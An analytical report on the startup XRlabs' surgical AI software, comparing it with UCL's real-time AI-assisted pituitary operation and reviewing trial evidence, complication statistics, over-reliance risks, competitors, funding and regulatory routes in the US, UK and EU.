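XRlabs has published no clinical results for SurgicalOS. The closest independent comparison is a system that researchers at University College London (UCL) built to analyse live video of pituitary operations. In May 2026 the neurosurgeon Hani Marcus and the surgical resident Danyal Khan used it while removing a tumour at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery. University College London Hospitals (UCLH), the NHS trust that runs the hospital, waited until 27 August to announce the operation so that the patient could recover, according to The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind*.

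The patient, Rhys Hibbert, was 48 and had an 11 mm tumour that pressed on his optic nerves and narrowed his field of vision. The surgeons reached the tumour through his nose with an endoscope. This operation usually carries a 25–50% chance of leaving some tumour behind and a 0.5–2% chance of injuring a major blood vessel, according to The Morning's *World's first patient to undergo live AI-assisted brain surgery has tumour removed* (2026), a reprint of a BBC report. Hibbert's sight improved quickly, and he returned to work within weeks.

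UCL's announcement, which Human Progress quotes, credits AI with having "protected the sight" of the patient. That goes too far, because removing a tumour that presses on the optic nerves often restores vision without AI. The charity brainstrust pointed out that one successful case can't show that the software caused the result.

### A second screen for whom?

The software ran on NVIDIA's Clara IGX, a computing platform for medical devices, according to The National. XRlabs plans to move to a newer computer in the IGX family. Google and the National Institute for Health and Care Research, a UK government funder, paid for the trial. Eyesmart's *World-First AI-Guided Brain Surgery Saves UK Patient's Sight* (2026) also lists support from the Royal College of Surgeons, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Wellcome.

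In October 2023, when the researchers were still testing the software in simulated operations, Marcus told the BBC that surgeons might use it within two years (UCLH, 2023). It took about two years and seven months to reach a patient, longer than the team had hoped.

During Hibbert's operation, the software marked blood vessels and nerves on a second screen. The Morning reported that it also tracked the surgical instruments, but UCL wrote only that it had the potential to do so. The London team's paper, *Computer Vision for Real-Time Anatomical Navigation in Neurosurgery*, describes outlining anatomy and does not mention instruments. The system therefore has less in common with XRlabs' software than the headlines suggest, because XRlabs' software probably recognised mainly instruments at Lenox Hill.

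The accounts also differ on who was supposed to look at the screen. The trial's registration (NCT07568366, copied in Syfrah, 2026) describes tablets for surgical residents and nurses "rather than the lead surgeon", so that they can follow the operation without the surgeon having to stop and explain. Patient.info's plain-language version, *AI in Endoscopic Transsphenoidal Surgery*, states that patients' surgery will be exactly the same whether they join or not. But UCLH announced that the AI had helped the surgical team make "more precise decisions", according to *UK hospital touts 'first use' of AI to support neurosurgeon* (Paone, 2026).

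An article that Marcus co-wrote for The Pituitary Foundation, a patients' charity, partly explains the difference. The display is separate from the normal surgical video and stays off until the surgeon turns it on with a foot pedal. It shows how confident the model is. So the lead surgeon could see the output, contrary to the registration. The team may have changed the design after submitting the registration in March, since it had already tested a pedal in simulation.

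The London team describes the system in its paper as an "educational adjunct" on a secondary monitor, and lists direct support for surgical decisions as a later stage. That is probably the best description of the software's purpose in these operations. UCLH implies in its announcement that the display changed a decision, but no published result shows this. The announcement is not exactly false, because a surgeon who can switch on a map of the arteries may well use it. Khan, a resident, was also one of the two people operating, so teaching Khan could have informed the operation.

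### What the trial will measure

The registration sets out two stages, following the IDEAL framework. The first tests feasibility in about six operations. The second assesses early safety in 20 to 30 operations and gives the engineers a chance to fix problems. Patients must be adults who can consent and are having endoscopic pituitary surgery through the nose. The trial excludes operations through an opening in the skull, which are presumably the kind XRlabs would encounter most often with an exoscope.

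The main outcome is whether live analysis is practical, which the researchers judge from observation, questionnaires and interviews with the surgical team. Secondary outcomes are safety, educational value and how patients fare over about a year. The safety measures include whether the system distracts the surgeon or disrupts the team, and the accuracy, stability and delay of its output. XRlabs has not published results for any of these measures.

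The trial has no control group. The software is used for every patient, so the researchers can compare results only with those of earlier patients, who may have differed in other ways. The registration lists January 2029 as the expected date for the last results. It also lists an expected start date of 1 June 2026, which is after the operation on Hibbert, but such dates are estimates and the team may have started early.

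The first results cover six patients. The software ran in four of the operations and failed before surgery in the other two, both times because of the same fault when the system restarted. The researchers found no complications due to AI and no significant distraction of the surgeon. Between cases, they improved the system by adding the carotid arteries to the structures it outlined, enlarging the training data and upgrading the hardware.

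The Pituitary Foundation's September article instead refers to "the first six operations in which the system was successfully used". Two more successful operations may have taken place by then, or the article may have counted all six patients as successes. The paper is the better source for the first group. Two failures in six is a high rate, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 78%. The failures did little harm because the surgeon's ordinary picture never passed through the software, as video processed for a headset would.

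### Two claims to be first

UCLH claimed the first use of AI "to support a neurosurgeon in real time during live surgery", which covers any kind of AI and any neurosurgical operation. XRlabs had made a much narrower claim in March. Even the broader version of that claim covered only exoscopes with physical AI.

The London operation used an endoscope, so it doesn't affect XRlabs' claim. The Lenox Hill operation does affect UCLH's claim, because XRlabs wrote that its software tracked instruments and recognised the scene while Langer operated, at least six weeks before Hibbert's surgery. If even the instrument tracking worked as described, AI had already supported a neurosurgeon in real time. XRlabs has published no evidence of what the software contributed, but there is no such published evidence for Hibbert's operation either.

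*First-in-human, real-time artificial intelligence assisted cerebral aneurysm coiling*, which appeared before the London operation, describes another possible predecessor, software that warns doctors when a device moves unexpectedly during aneurysm coiling. In coiling, the doctor passes a fine tube through the blood vessels and packs the aneurysm with soft metal wire. Whether this contradicts UCLH's claim depends on whether treatment inside a vessel counts as surgery, and people in the field could reasonably disagree about that.

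The London paper more carefully claims to be the first clinical evaluation of real-time AI *anatomical navigation* in neurosurgery. This is consistent with the evidence above, since the aneurysm software monitored devices and XRlabs has published no evaluation. The researchers searched PubMed and Embase, two large databases of medical papers, and found earlier clinical evaluations only in general surgery. Surgeons in Japan, for example, were already using a tool that colours anatomy on live video when a London hospital adopted it for a bowel operation, according to Hello Rayo's *New AI tool which colour-codes the body during live surgery*.

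Being first matters to a company that is raising money, though little to a patient. In October XRlabs described its new round as building on "a run of landmark clinical firsts". The London team reported its failures, which is the more useful difference between the two projects.

### Does live assistance change what surgeons do?

The London group had tested its approach on still images before using it in the operating theatre. Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery*. They trained a model on 640 images from 64 operations and asked people to outline anatomy with and without its help. With the model's help, the average overlap with the correct outline rose from 70.7% to 77.5%, according to The Next Web. Medical students improved most, from 66.2% to 78.9%.

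The model alone scored 79.1% on test images. Students using it did almost exactly as well, as one would expect if they mostly copied its answers. Copying may be reasonable for beginners, but the experiment therefore can't show whether the students learned to recognise the anatomy themselves, or what they would do when the model was wrong.

A later experiment was closer to real surgery. In *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery*, 19 neurosurgeons (15 trainees and 4 experts) removed simulated tumours from realistic models. Each operated once with AI and once without, in random order and at least two weeks apart. Comparing surgeons with themselves matters in a small study because skill varies so much between surgeons. Randomising the order stops the benefit of practice from favouring one condition.

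| Average score | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill, all 19 surgeons (higher is better) | 17.32 | 19.79 |
| Technical skill, 15 trainees | 16.60 | 19.20 |
| Workload, all 19 surgeons (lower is better) | 22.26 | 26.42 |

The skill score is OSATS, a standard scale on which assessors rate things like tissue and instrument handling. The overall gain of about 2.5 points is substantial, equal to 0.6 of the standard deviation between surgeons. If the software had no effect, a gain at least this large would arise by chance about 2.7% of the time (*p* = 0.027). This is reasonable evidence that live assistance can change how surgeons perform, at least in a simulator.

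The paper attributes the improvement mainly to trainees and describes the experts' performance as high and stable. Its own averages give only weak support for that distinction. If all 19 surgeons contributed to both averages, the four experts must have averaged

(19 × 17.32 − 15 × 16.60) / 4 ≈ 20.0 without AI

(19 × 19.79 − 15 × 19.20) / 4 ≈ 22.0 with AI

The experts gained about 2 points, not much less than the trainees' 2.6. With only four experts, their gain could easily be chance, and so could the difference between the two groups. It is still plausible that beginners benefit more, as the students did with still images, but this experiment can't establish whether they do.

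It also cannot show whether patients would do better. Surgeons who handle a model better should cause fewer injuries, but injuries are rare, and a surgeon can improve on a rating scale without avoiding any. The London researchers searched the literature and found no earlier published evaluation of live AI navigation in neurosurgical patients, randomised or not.

The evidence for AI is far better in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The software draws a box around possible polyps on the live video. Hassan and colleagues (2023) pooled 21 randomised trials with 18,232 patients and found that doctors detected at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 44.0% of patients with AI and 35.9% without. Live AI can therefore change what doctors do during a procedure. But pointing out something a doctor might overlook is easier to get right than showing where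 it is safe to cut, and a false alarm over a polyp usually wastes a few seconds.

### Distraction and over-reliance

Surgeons in the simulation reported 19% more workload with AI than without. An extra display gives them more to read and compare with their own judgement, and perhaps to disagree with. The increase might shrink with practice, but it might be larger in a real operation, where the surgeon is already managing bleeding and talking to the anaesthetist.

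During the four operations on patients, researchers watched for distraction in the theatre, and reviewers later checked recordings of the surgery and the room. They found none. This is encouraging, but the display was on a separate monitor and stayed off most of the time, so it had little opportunity to distract anyone. The result is weak evidence about whether labels that float permanently in a headset would be distracting.

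An older experiment suggests that labels drawn over the picture can make surgeons miss other things in view. In *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation* (Dixon, Daly and colleagues, 2013), 32 surgeons and trainees guided an endoscope to a target in a cadaver, some using ordinary video and others using video with the anatomy outlined on top. The outlines halved the typical error, from 4.1 millimetres to 2.1. But the researchers had placed signs of a serious complication in plain view near the target. Seven of the 17 people with ordinary video noticed the complication, and none of the 15 with outlines did.

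That experiment did not use AI, and the outlines were accurate. The participants concentrated so hard on following the outlines that they missed something else. A surgical co-pilot could have the same effect even if it recognised everything correctly, so accuracy tests alone won't reveal this problem.

Over-reliance is a different problem, in which people accept the software's output when they should have questioned it. Whether assistance helps overall depends on how often this happens. Suppose a surgeon would misjudge 2% of decisions about where an artery lies, the software is wrong in 10%, and the two make their mistakes independently. If correct output rescues half of the surgeon's mistakes, it prevents

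0.02 × 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.9% of decisions from going wrong.

If wrong output misleads a surgeon who would otherwise have been right one time in ten, it causes

0.98 × 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.98% to go wrong.

These numbers are invented, but they show how software that is right 90% of the time could leave a good surgeon slightly worse off. If wrong output misled the surgeon only one time in twenty, the harm would halve and the software would help on balance. A surgeon who misjudges 10% of decisions gives the software five times as many mistakes to correct, which is one reason to expect trainees to benefit more.

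Showing the model's confidence should help surgeons decide when to ignore its output, if that confidence is realistic. Showing high confidence in a wrong output would make things worse. The London researchers have left over-reliance for later study. They could test it in the simulator by showing surgeons some deliberately wrong outlines and counting how many follow them, which would be quicker and safer than waiting for mistakes in patients.

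Long use of AI may also weaken a doctor's own skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may have contributed to the drop. Still, a fall that large is a good reason to check surgeons' unaided performance regularly. Surgeons using the London system also need to be able to manage without it because it failed to start in two of its first six operations.

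### What a hundred cases can prove

XRlabs has said that surgeons used its platform in over one hundred cases, but it has not reported how many patients had complications.

If the true complication rate is *p*, and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no complications in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

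A record of no complications in 100 operations is still compatible with a true complication rate of up to 2.95%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three. With one complication, the upper limit rises to about 4.7%.

A 3% rate might be acceptable for a minor complication, but it would be alarming for injury to a major artery, which usually occurs in 0.5–2% of pituitary operations. At a rate of 1%, a surgeon without AI would have a 37% chance of completing 100 operations without such an injury. A record of 100 operations without one is therefore weak evidence that the software is safe, and no evidence that it makes surgery safer.

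Most of the hundred were presumably planning cases, so they reveal little about the risks of live assistance. The upper limit rises quickly as the number of relevant cases falls:

| Cases without a complication | Highest rate still compatible (95% limit) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 30, the target for the London trial | 9.5% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 4, the London operations in which the software ran | 53% |
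| 1 | 95% |

Lenox Hill is the only live XRlabs operation with a detailed public account. Even if that patient recovered perfectly, the bottom row applies.

These calculations assume that someone looked for complications and counted all of them. A company can count a case on the day of the operation, but an infection or a leak of brain fluid may appear days later in another hospital. Surgeons also tend to try new tools on simpler cases first, which makes early results look better than later ones.

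Small series are useful for finding common faults. If something goes wrong in one operation in ten, a series of 30 has a 96% chance of showing it at least once. The London team found its restart fault within six operations. It therefore makes sense to begin with a few closely observed operations, and a list of what went wrong in XRlabs' first hundred cases would be more useful than the case total.

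Showing that software *reduces* complications takes far more patients. For a trial with two equal groups, the approximate number needed in each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the complication rates without and with the software. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as its power. To detect a fall from 5% to 4%, the calculation is

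7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0384) / 0.0001 ≈ 6,700 patients per group

or more than 13,000 altogether. XRlabs' hundred cases are less than 1% of that, and they have no comparison group.

Reductions in rarer injuries are no easier to detect. A trial would need about 4,700 patients per group to detect a halving of artery injuries from 1% to 0.5%. UK surgeons who do this operation perform 10 to 20 a year on average, so 100 of them would need about six years to treat enough patients. A company with an $8.4 million seed round can't run a trial that large, and probably no company would run one before selling a product.

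A trial could be smaller if it measured a more common outcome. Surgeons leave some tumour behind in 25–50% of pituitary operations, and a scan can measure it. If software reduced that rate from 35% to 25%, a trial with about 325 patients per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Several hospitals could run such a trial together in a few years. XRlabs would need a similarly common outcome for the open brain operations in which surgeons use exoscopes, such as the amount of tumour left on a scan or how often a surgeon has to reposition a clip on an aneurysm. The trial should also count complications, because software that encourages surgeons to remove more tumour could lead them to cut too close to an artery.

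## The investors and competing companies in 2026

XRlabs can afford such a trial only if investors fund it, and they will compare the company with others that already sell similar products.

### Playground Global and Eka Ventures

Playground Global started in 2015 and invests in young deep tech companies, which build on new science or engineering. It was managing more than $1.2 billion when Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, joined as a partner in March 2025. Its investments include PsiQuantum, which is building a quantum computer; Agility Robotics, which makes robots; and Strand Therapeutics, which is developing mRNA treatments for cancer. Its partners also take board seats and advise chief executives.

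Playground Global's third fund raised $410 million in 2023. The firm planned first investments of $1 million to $20 million from it, in seed rounds and the Series A rounds that usually follow. XRlabs' round would fit that range, but the money probably came from the $475 million fourth fund, which the firm announced on 18 May 2026.

In that announcement, Playground Global (2026) complained that Silicon Valley had drifted into "abstractions like the metaverse" and neglected the physical world. Most of the post is about chips and electricity, and it mentions medicine only in passing. XRlabs, whose software shows surgeons virtual objects in a headset, is therefore a slightly odd choice. Playground doesn't seem to have explained it publicly, and Bipsiq gives no reason. My best guess is that Playground was interested in the link to automation, one of its main fields, since XRlabs wants its software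 eventually to control surgical cameras as well as interpret their pictures.

Venture funds lose money on many of their companies and rely on a few large successes. If Playground still held 10% of XRlabs after later rounds, the company would have to be worth $4.75 billion for that stake to repay Playground's whole fund, or $475 million to repay a tenth of it. Selling planning software to a modest number of hospitals would not make it worth that much. This may be why XRlabs (2026) promised in the headline of its October release to reach "every operating room".

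Eka Ventures backs early-stage companies with social or environmental benefits. In XRlabs' October 2025 release about the TIME award, Eka partner Camilla Dolan said Eka backed the company because it was "unbundling the legacy software and robotics ecosystem". In other words, hospitals often get a device and its software from one manufacturer, and Eka expects them to start buying the software separately. A quote in a press release is weak evidence. Eka's decision to invest again after watching the company for twenty months is a somewhat better sign, although existing investors often join a new round simply to stop their share from shrinking.

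### Other surgical AI rounds in 2026

Scopia Surgical, in Montreal, is developing the product most like SurgicalOS. *Scopia Surgical raises $2.65 million to build a GPS for robotic surgery* (Nichols, 2026) describes software that will show a model made from the patient's scans alongside the live view during robotic soft-tissue surgery, such as gynaecological and bowel operations. Scopia has seven employees and is preparing its first feasibility studies, at two hospitals in Montreal and one in South Carolina. That puts it behind XRlabs, which has already tried its live system on a patient.

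Surgeons usually write the official report of an operation from memory, often hours later. *Uncovr raises $7M for AI that documents surgery* (Dina, 2026) describes software from Uncovr, a company in New York and Paris, that produces the report and the billing codes from a video of the operation. HIT Consultant wrote that the money would help Uncovr expand across leading hospitals. The software should be easier to introduce than a co-pilot because it doesn't guide the surgeon, who can correct mistakes in the report before signing it. It also has to recognise much of what a co-pilot must recognise during surgery. If hospitals let Uncovr learn from their recordings, it could collect training data for live assistance while earning money from reports.

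SPCTR, in the Netherlands, has the most patient data of the group. Its device combines optical imaging with AI to look for tumour cells at the edge of tissue the surgeon has just removed. Doctors normally get this result days later, and if it shows tumour cells at the edge, the patient may need a second operation. According to IO+'s *Dutch startup SPCTR raises €2.8M for AI-guided cancer surgery* (2026), a first study involved 200 patients and the company called the early results promising. A larger study comes next, and the device does not yet have the CE mark it needs for sale in the EU.

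SPCTR can also test its product more cheaply than XRlabs can. It says that surgeons find tumour cells at the edge of the removed tissue in 10.8% of Dutch breast-conserving operations. A trial would need about 400 patients per group to detect a halving of that rate, by the formula used above for complications. That is far fewer than a trial on rare artery injuries would need.

Mosaic Intelligence Labs, in San Francisco, is building a catheter, a thin tube that doctors guide through blood vessels. *Mosaic raises $47m to build surgical machines that navigate blood vessels* (Dina, 2026) reports that the tip will bend by itself to follow the right vessel as the surgeon feeds the catheter in. Sensors will supply a constantly updated 3D view from inside the vessel. Mosaic is only a year old and has to develop both software and a new instrument that steers itself inside the patient, so the catheter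 is probably years from routine use.

Illuminant, in Los Angeles, raised $8.4 million, the same amount as XRlabs. It makes a surgical lamp that projects the patient's anatomy onto their skin during spinal surgery (Fortune, 2026). The lamp tracks the patient with adhesive markers and computer vision, according to AuntMinnie's *Illuminant Surgical raises $8.4M for image-based surgical guidance*, and the company is preparing to launch it.

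| Company | Raised | Lead investors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | $47 million, in two seed rounds | 8VC and Fundomo | Dina |
| XRlabs | $8.4 million seed | Playground Global | Bipsiq |
| Illuminant | $8.4 million seed | Wing 2 Wing Ventures | Fortune |
| Uncovr | $7 million seed | Index Ventures | Dina |
| SPCTR | €2.8 million | None named | IO+ |
| Scopia | 2.65 million Canadian dollars, pre-seed | Anges Québec and Linearis Ventures | Nichols |

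XRlabs' round looks ordinary in size compared with its competitors' rounds. Mosaic raised more than five times as much, but it is developing new hardware, which costs more. The amounts raised are also a poor measure of how well the products work, since SPCTR has studied 200 patients and raised one of the smallest sums.

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz calculated that healthcare received 7% of the funding for robotics and physical AI start-ups in 2025, and it saw room for growth, according to EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz sees room for growth in healthcare robotics*. But the low share might equally mean that investors dislike slow approvals and slow sales to hospitals.

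If XRlabs employed 25 people at the $200,000 a year each assumed earlier, they would cost $5 million a year and use up the $8.4 million in about 20 months, by June 2028. Scopia, which is at an earlier stage, hopes to get US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance within 24 months. Unless XRlabs moves faster than that, hires fewer people or earns a lot from XRlabs SIM, it will probably need to raise more money before it can sell SurgicalOS in the United States.

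### Rivals with products on the market

Medivis, an American company, already offers much of what XRlabs is planning. Its product page, *Surgical Intelligence*, describes a planning program with FDA clearance and a CE mark. The program segments the spine, brain tumours and full-body CT scans after the user marks a few starting points. A second product, Medivis Navigation, uses the plan to guide the surgeon during the operation. An optical tracker follows the instruments and the patient, and the guidance appears on a monitor or in a headset. The FDA has cleared Medivis Navigation for cranial and spinal surgery, but its use in the rest of the body is still investigational. The headset can also show images from endoscopes and microscopes.

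Medivis' guidance relies mainly on scans and tracked positions. If the brain has sagged since the scan, the system may point to where the tumour was when the scan was taken, unless the surgeon updates the images. Software that recognises anatomy in live video could show where a structure is now, provided the structure is visible. This is the clearest advantage XRlabs could have over Medivis, but it is also the part of SurgicalOS least supported by evidence.

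Both companies also use the phrase "Surgical Intelligence". XRlabs calls itself "the Surgical Intelligence company", and Medivis uses the phrase as the title of its product page. Verdict described the video company Theator as having a "surgical intelligence platform" before XRlabs existed. In March, NeuroNews reported XRlabs' claim to have the first such platform that works with any manufacturer's device. That claim is open to challenge because Medivis connects to several makers' headsets and scopes, though it may have added some of those connections after March.

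Surgical Theater, another American company, chose to work closely with one large manufacturer, Medtronic. The FDA cleared the latest version of Surgical Theater's spinal system, SyncAR Spine, in October 2025. According to BONEZONE's *Allowing Surgeons to See Surgery in a Whole New Way*, the system works with Medtronic's StealthStation navigation equipment and tracks the drill so surgeons can follow how much bone they have removed. Erik Bruskotter, who runs Surgical Theater's US sales, called the anatomy display "more of a general location finder", which is probably a fair description of what most of these products can do with soft tissue.

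Proprio used the co-pilot idea before XRlabs did. Its chief executive, Gabe Jones, described its system, Paradigm, to Verdict as an "intelligent co-pilot for the most difficult moments in a surgery". Paradigm uses cameras and computer vision to give the surgeon a live 3D view of the anatomy. Proprio was still waiting for FDA clearance at the time, and received it for spinal surgery in 2023.

All three companies have clearance for the spine, which is an easier place to start than the brain. Vertebrae are rigid and show up clearly on CT, so a scan stays accurate for longer. The result of placing a screw is also easy to measure. Medivis' chief executive, Osamah Choudhry, told BONEZONE that early data showed surgeons placing implants 19% faster than with standard navigation. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure whether patients recover better.

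These products have clearance but aren't standard equipment. Medivis' president, Christopher Morley, blamed surgeons' lack of awareness, while Gianluca Olgiati of Medacta, which sells a similar system for joint replacement, blamed resistance to change in operating theatres. XRlabs will face the same obstacles even if its software works.

Large manufacturers are entering the market too. The surgical equipment maker Stryker has FDA authorisation for SportSuite Vision, which shows surgeons live imaging on Apple's Vision Pro, according to Barrientos in *A Surgeon Just Performed Hip Surgery Wearing Apple Vision Pro*. GE HealthCare led a $24 million Series A in MediView, whose FDA-cleared system combines CT scans with live ultrasound, according to AuntMinnie's *MediView closes $24M Series A funding round*. XRlabs may also face competition from SymphonyMR, a new company formed by the team behind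 the pituitary operation in Pittsburgh. Pitt Neurosurgery reported that SymphonyMR had filed five patents and was negotiating seed investment.

### Adding software to equipment that hospitals own

XRlabs' main commercial argument is that hospitals can keep the equipment they have. In January, the company described SurgicalOS as a retrofit layer for both hospitals and device manufacturers. Exoscopes are expensive, and hospitals expect to use them for years. If a co-pilot came only with a new exoscope, many hospitals would have to wait until their old one wore out. A retrofit needs only a computer, the software and perhaps a headset, and surgeons can keep using a familiar instrument.

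It could also give XRlabs a larger market. A manufacturer that writes software for its own exoscope can sell it only to its own customers, but XRlabs could sell to every manufacturer's customers, or license the software to manufacturers that don't want to develop their own. Investors seem to like this model. Nichols lists compatibility with existing systems among the things that attracted Scopia's backers.

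But adapting and testing the software for each device is expensive. In a hypothetical example, the work costs $300,000 for one model of exoscope, and each hospital brings in $60,000 a year after support costs. Five hospitals would repay the work in a year. Two would take two and a half years, and the manufacturer might have replaced the model by then. XRlabs will therefore probably support a few popular devices well before it supports every device.

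XRlabs also depends on companies that may become its competitors. A manufacturer could change its video format, charge for access or introduce its own AI, and Olympus has not said it will keep the ORBEYE compatible. Manufacturers would find it hard to cut XRlabs off completely, since hospitals need ordinary video outputs for monitors and recording. They are more likely to keep the most useful connections, such as the controls for focus and zoom, for themselves.

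SurgicalOS will also need navigation data, which video doesn't contain. That data comes from a separate system, often made by a company such as Medtronic. Surgical Theater already integrates with Medtronic's system, and XRlabs would need a similar integration. Even with Omar Ishrak as chair, XRlabs will have to give Medtronic a commercial reason to agree.

### When a headset maker stops

Headsets are a less secure basis than exoscopes. Microsoft stopped making its HoloLens headsets in December 2024, according to *HoloLens 2's Exit Exposes a Hardware Problem for Medical AR* (Williams, 2026), an article for the trade site The XR Beat. Microsoft will provide monthly security updates until December 2027, but hospitals also need spare parts and replacements. Sira Medical still sells an FDA-cleared planning program for HoloLens 2, but its co-founder Rick Beberman told Williams that health systems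 "understandably don't want to invest in a sunsetting product".

Headsets differ in their lenses, cameras and tracking, and any of these can change where a virtual object appears. The company therefore has to repeat its accuracy tests when it moves its software to another headset, and may need new regulatory work as well. A small company could spend a good part of a seed round on this without adding anything a surgeon would notice.

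Surgeons at Imperial used XRlabs' planning software on the Magic Leap 2, a headset whose future is also uncertain. In July 2026, Magic Leap planned to cut 193 jobs in Florida as it moved away from making its own headsets (Williams, 2026, *Magic Leap Layoffs*). It now wants to make waveguides, thin pieces of glass that carry an image to the eye, and help other companies build devices. Hospitals that use XRlabs SIM on a Magic Leap 2 will probably have to change headsets within a few years.

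The outlook for Apple's Vision Pro, which XRlabs used at Lenox Hill, is mixed. The XR Beat reported 200 layoffs at Apple in 2026, including 100 in Vision Pro roles, as the gaming and immersive video teams, whose work surgeons don't need, shrank. Apple later confirmed 147 layoffs. The XR Beat also noted that Apple was hiring for Vision Pro hardware, which suggests it is still working on headsets, though not necessarily on one that suits a hospital. Operating theatres are probably too small a market to influence Apple's plans.

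Losing the Vision Pro would be inconvenient for SurgicalOS, but the headset is optional and the software could show its labels on an ordinary monitor. The loss would affect XRlabs SIM more, because much of its appeal is viewing the anatomy in a headset. Medivis has reduced this risk by supporting headsets from Meta, Apple and Microsoft, making its own AR glasses, and offering a 3D monitor that needs no glasses. XRlabs could do something similar, but it would have to test its software on every display it added.

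## What approval in the UK, the EU and the US requires

XRlabs has to satisfy the rules in each of its three target markets to sell SurgicalOS there. Regulators start from the intended use, the manufacturer's statement of what the product does, for whom and in which operations. A few words in that statement can determine whether the company needs a bench test or a clinical trial.

### Where the two products stand

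SurgicalOS was still in development in October, so it would not be expected to have approval yet. In March, XRlabs wrote that it maintained its platform as medical device software "where applicable", with processes appropriate to its classification, without naming the class.

XRlabs SIM is harder to classify because surgeons already use it. Software that only teaches anatomy is generally not a medical device, but software for planning an operation on a particular patient usually is. Imperial's surgeons did not rely on XRlabs SIM to plan the operation on Jacqueline's aneurysm.

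The FDA's *Augmented Reality and Virtual Reality in Medical Devices* lists more than a hundred products authorised in the United States up to 21 October 2025. None is from XRlabs, but the FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive. Team Consulting's *Creating a custom SaMD application for surgical planning*, an undated case study, describes a desktop program that the contractor built for XRlabs in eight weeks. The program turns uploaded scans into a 3D model and passes it to the headset through a QR code. It was a prototype to support an FDA submission, and detailed design was still to come. XRlabs SIM therefore probably had no US clearance at that point, though it may have obtained it since.

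A planning tool should be fairly easy to clear. The FDA cleared Medivis' SurgicalAR in 2019 and a Dutch company's Surgical Reality Viewer in January 2026, both as medium-risk software for handling medical images (FDA, 2019, 2026). For the UK and the EU, XRlabs could publish its registration and risk class, which it left out of its January and March releases.

### Permission for the New York operation

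In January, XRlabs wrote that its early clinical evaluation was taking place "under appropriate oversight". In its March release about Lenox Hill, the company named no study, ethics board or FDA permission.

US hospitals can use an unapproved device on patients in a study under the investigational device exemption. If the device poses a significant risk, both the FDA and an institutional review board, which protects research participants, must approve the study before it begins. If the risk is not significant, the board's approval is enough. The company proposes a risk category and the board decides, though the FDA can overrule it.

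The stronger case seems to be that the study posed a "significant risk", which would mean that the FDA should have approved it first. The surgeon operated from the headset view, and a failure at the wrong moment in brain surgery could cause serious injury. XRlabs could have argued that the risk was low because the exoscope was unmodified and its ordinary monitor was available.

Public records are unlikely to settle this. The FDA doesn't normally disclose these permissions, and US law doesn't require small feasibility studies of devices to appear in the public trial register, so a missing entry would not suggest that anyone broke the rules. UC San Diego was more open about its early work with the Vision Pro. According to Med Ed On The Go's *Clinical Trial Evaluates Spatial Computing App on Apple Vision Pro* (2024), the surgeons ran it as a feasibility study after two months of testing in a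 training centre. XRlabs could answer the question by naming the review board and the risk category.

### Showing video, labelling anatomy, moving the camera

US rules divide medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers the lowest-risk devices, and class III covers the highest-risk ones, such as heart valves, which usually need clinical trials. Most AI devices are in class II. SurgicalOS could be any of three quite different products, depending on which functions XRlabs includes.

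The simplest version would only show live video. Showing it on an extra monitor would attract little regulation in the United States, where equipment that transfers or displays data without analysing it counts as a "medical device data system". Regulation is stricter if the surgeon operates while looking through a headset. Stryker's SportSuite Vision shows live video of hip surgery in a headset, and on 17 July the FDA (2026) put it in class II. The FDA's order lists tissue injury, repeat surgery and display delay among the possible results of a software failure. It requires tests of delay, colour, distortion and spatial accuracy on every compatible headset, and instructions to keep an ordinary monitor available as a backup. XRlabs has not published any of these measurements for its own system.

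A second version would label what is in the picture. The closest precedent is the Instrument Exit Point software from Medtronic, which XRlabs' chair, Omar Ishrak, used to run. The FDA (2026) cleared it on 4 June. It tracks three types of instrument on Medtronic's surgical robot and, when one leaves the view, marks where it was last visible. The software is also in class II, and Medtronic kept its intended use narrow. It only gives information, does not estimate where the hidden instrument is, and removes the mark after a time so that surgeons don't rely on it too much.

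A third version would move the camera. Moon Surgical's ScoPilot already does this in abdominal surgery, using a robotic arm to make the camera follow an instrument tip the surgeon has chosen, according to a summary from Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy. Moon Surgical has to show that the arm moves smoothly, stops on command and behaves safely if the software loses track of the tip.

| Version | US precedent | US class and route | Likely EU class |
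|---|---|---|---|
| Live video in a headset | SportSuite Vision | II, De Novo | I or IIa |
| Labels on the picture | Instrument Exit Point | II, 510(k) | IIa to III, depending on the label |
| Automatic camera movement | ScoPilot | II, 510(k) | At least that of the equipment it moves |

Labelling could end up in a higher EU class than moving the camera, which sounds like the most dangerous of the three. A surgeon notices at once when the view drifts, but may believe a wrong label on an artery.

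### The American routes

Most companies use the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that their device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new questions about safety or effectiveness. By Innolitics' count, 84 of the 86 AI device authorisations in the second quarter of 2026 used the 510(k) route.

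The FDA can be flexible about what counts as equivalent. Medtronic's predicate was a system that estimates tissue oxygen levels, a very different task from finding instruments. The FDA accepted it because both products use AI to analyse surgical video and give the surgeon extra information.

If a low- or moderate-risk device has no suitable predicate, the company can ask the FDA to create a new category through a De Novo request. Later products in that category can use 510(k). The law gives the FDA 120 days to decide on a De Novo request, but Stryker's took 318, according to Whitfield (2026), in *Stryker's Vision Pro Surgery App Spent 318 Days at FDA*. Medtronic's 510(k) took 174 days.

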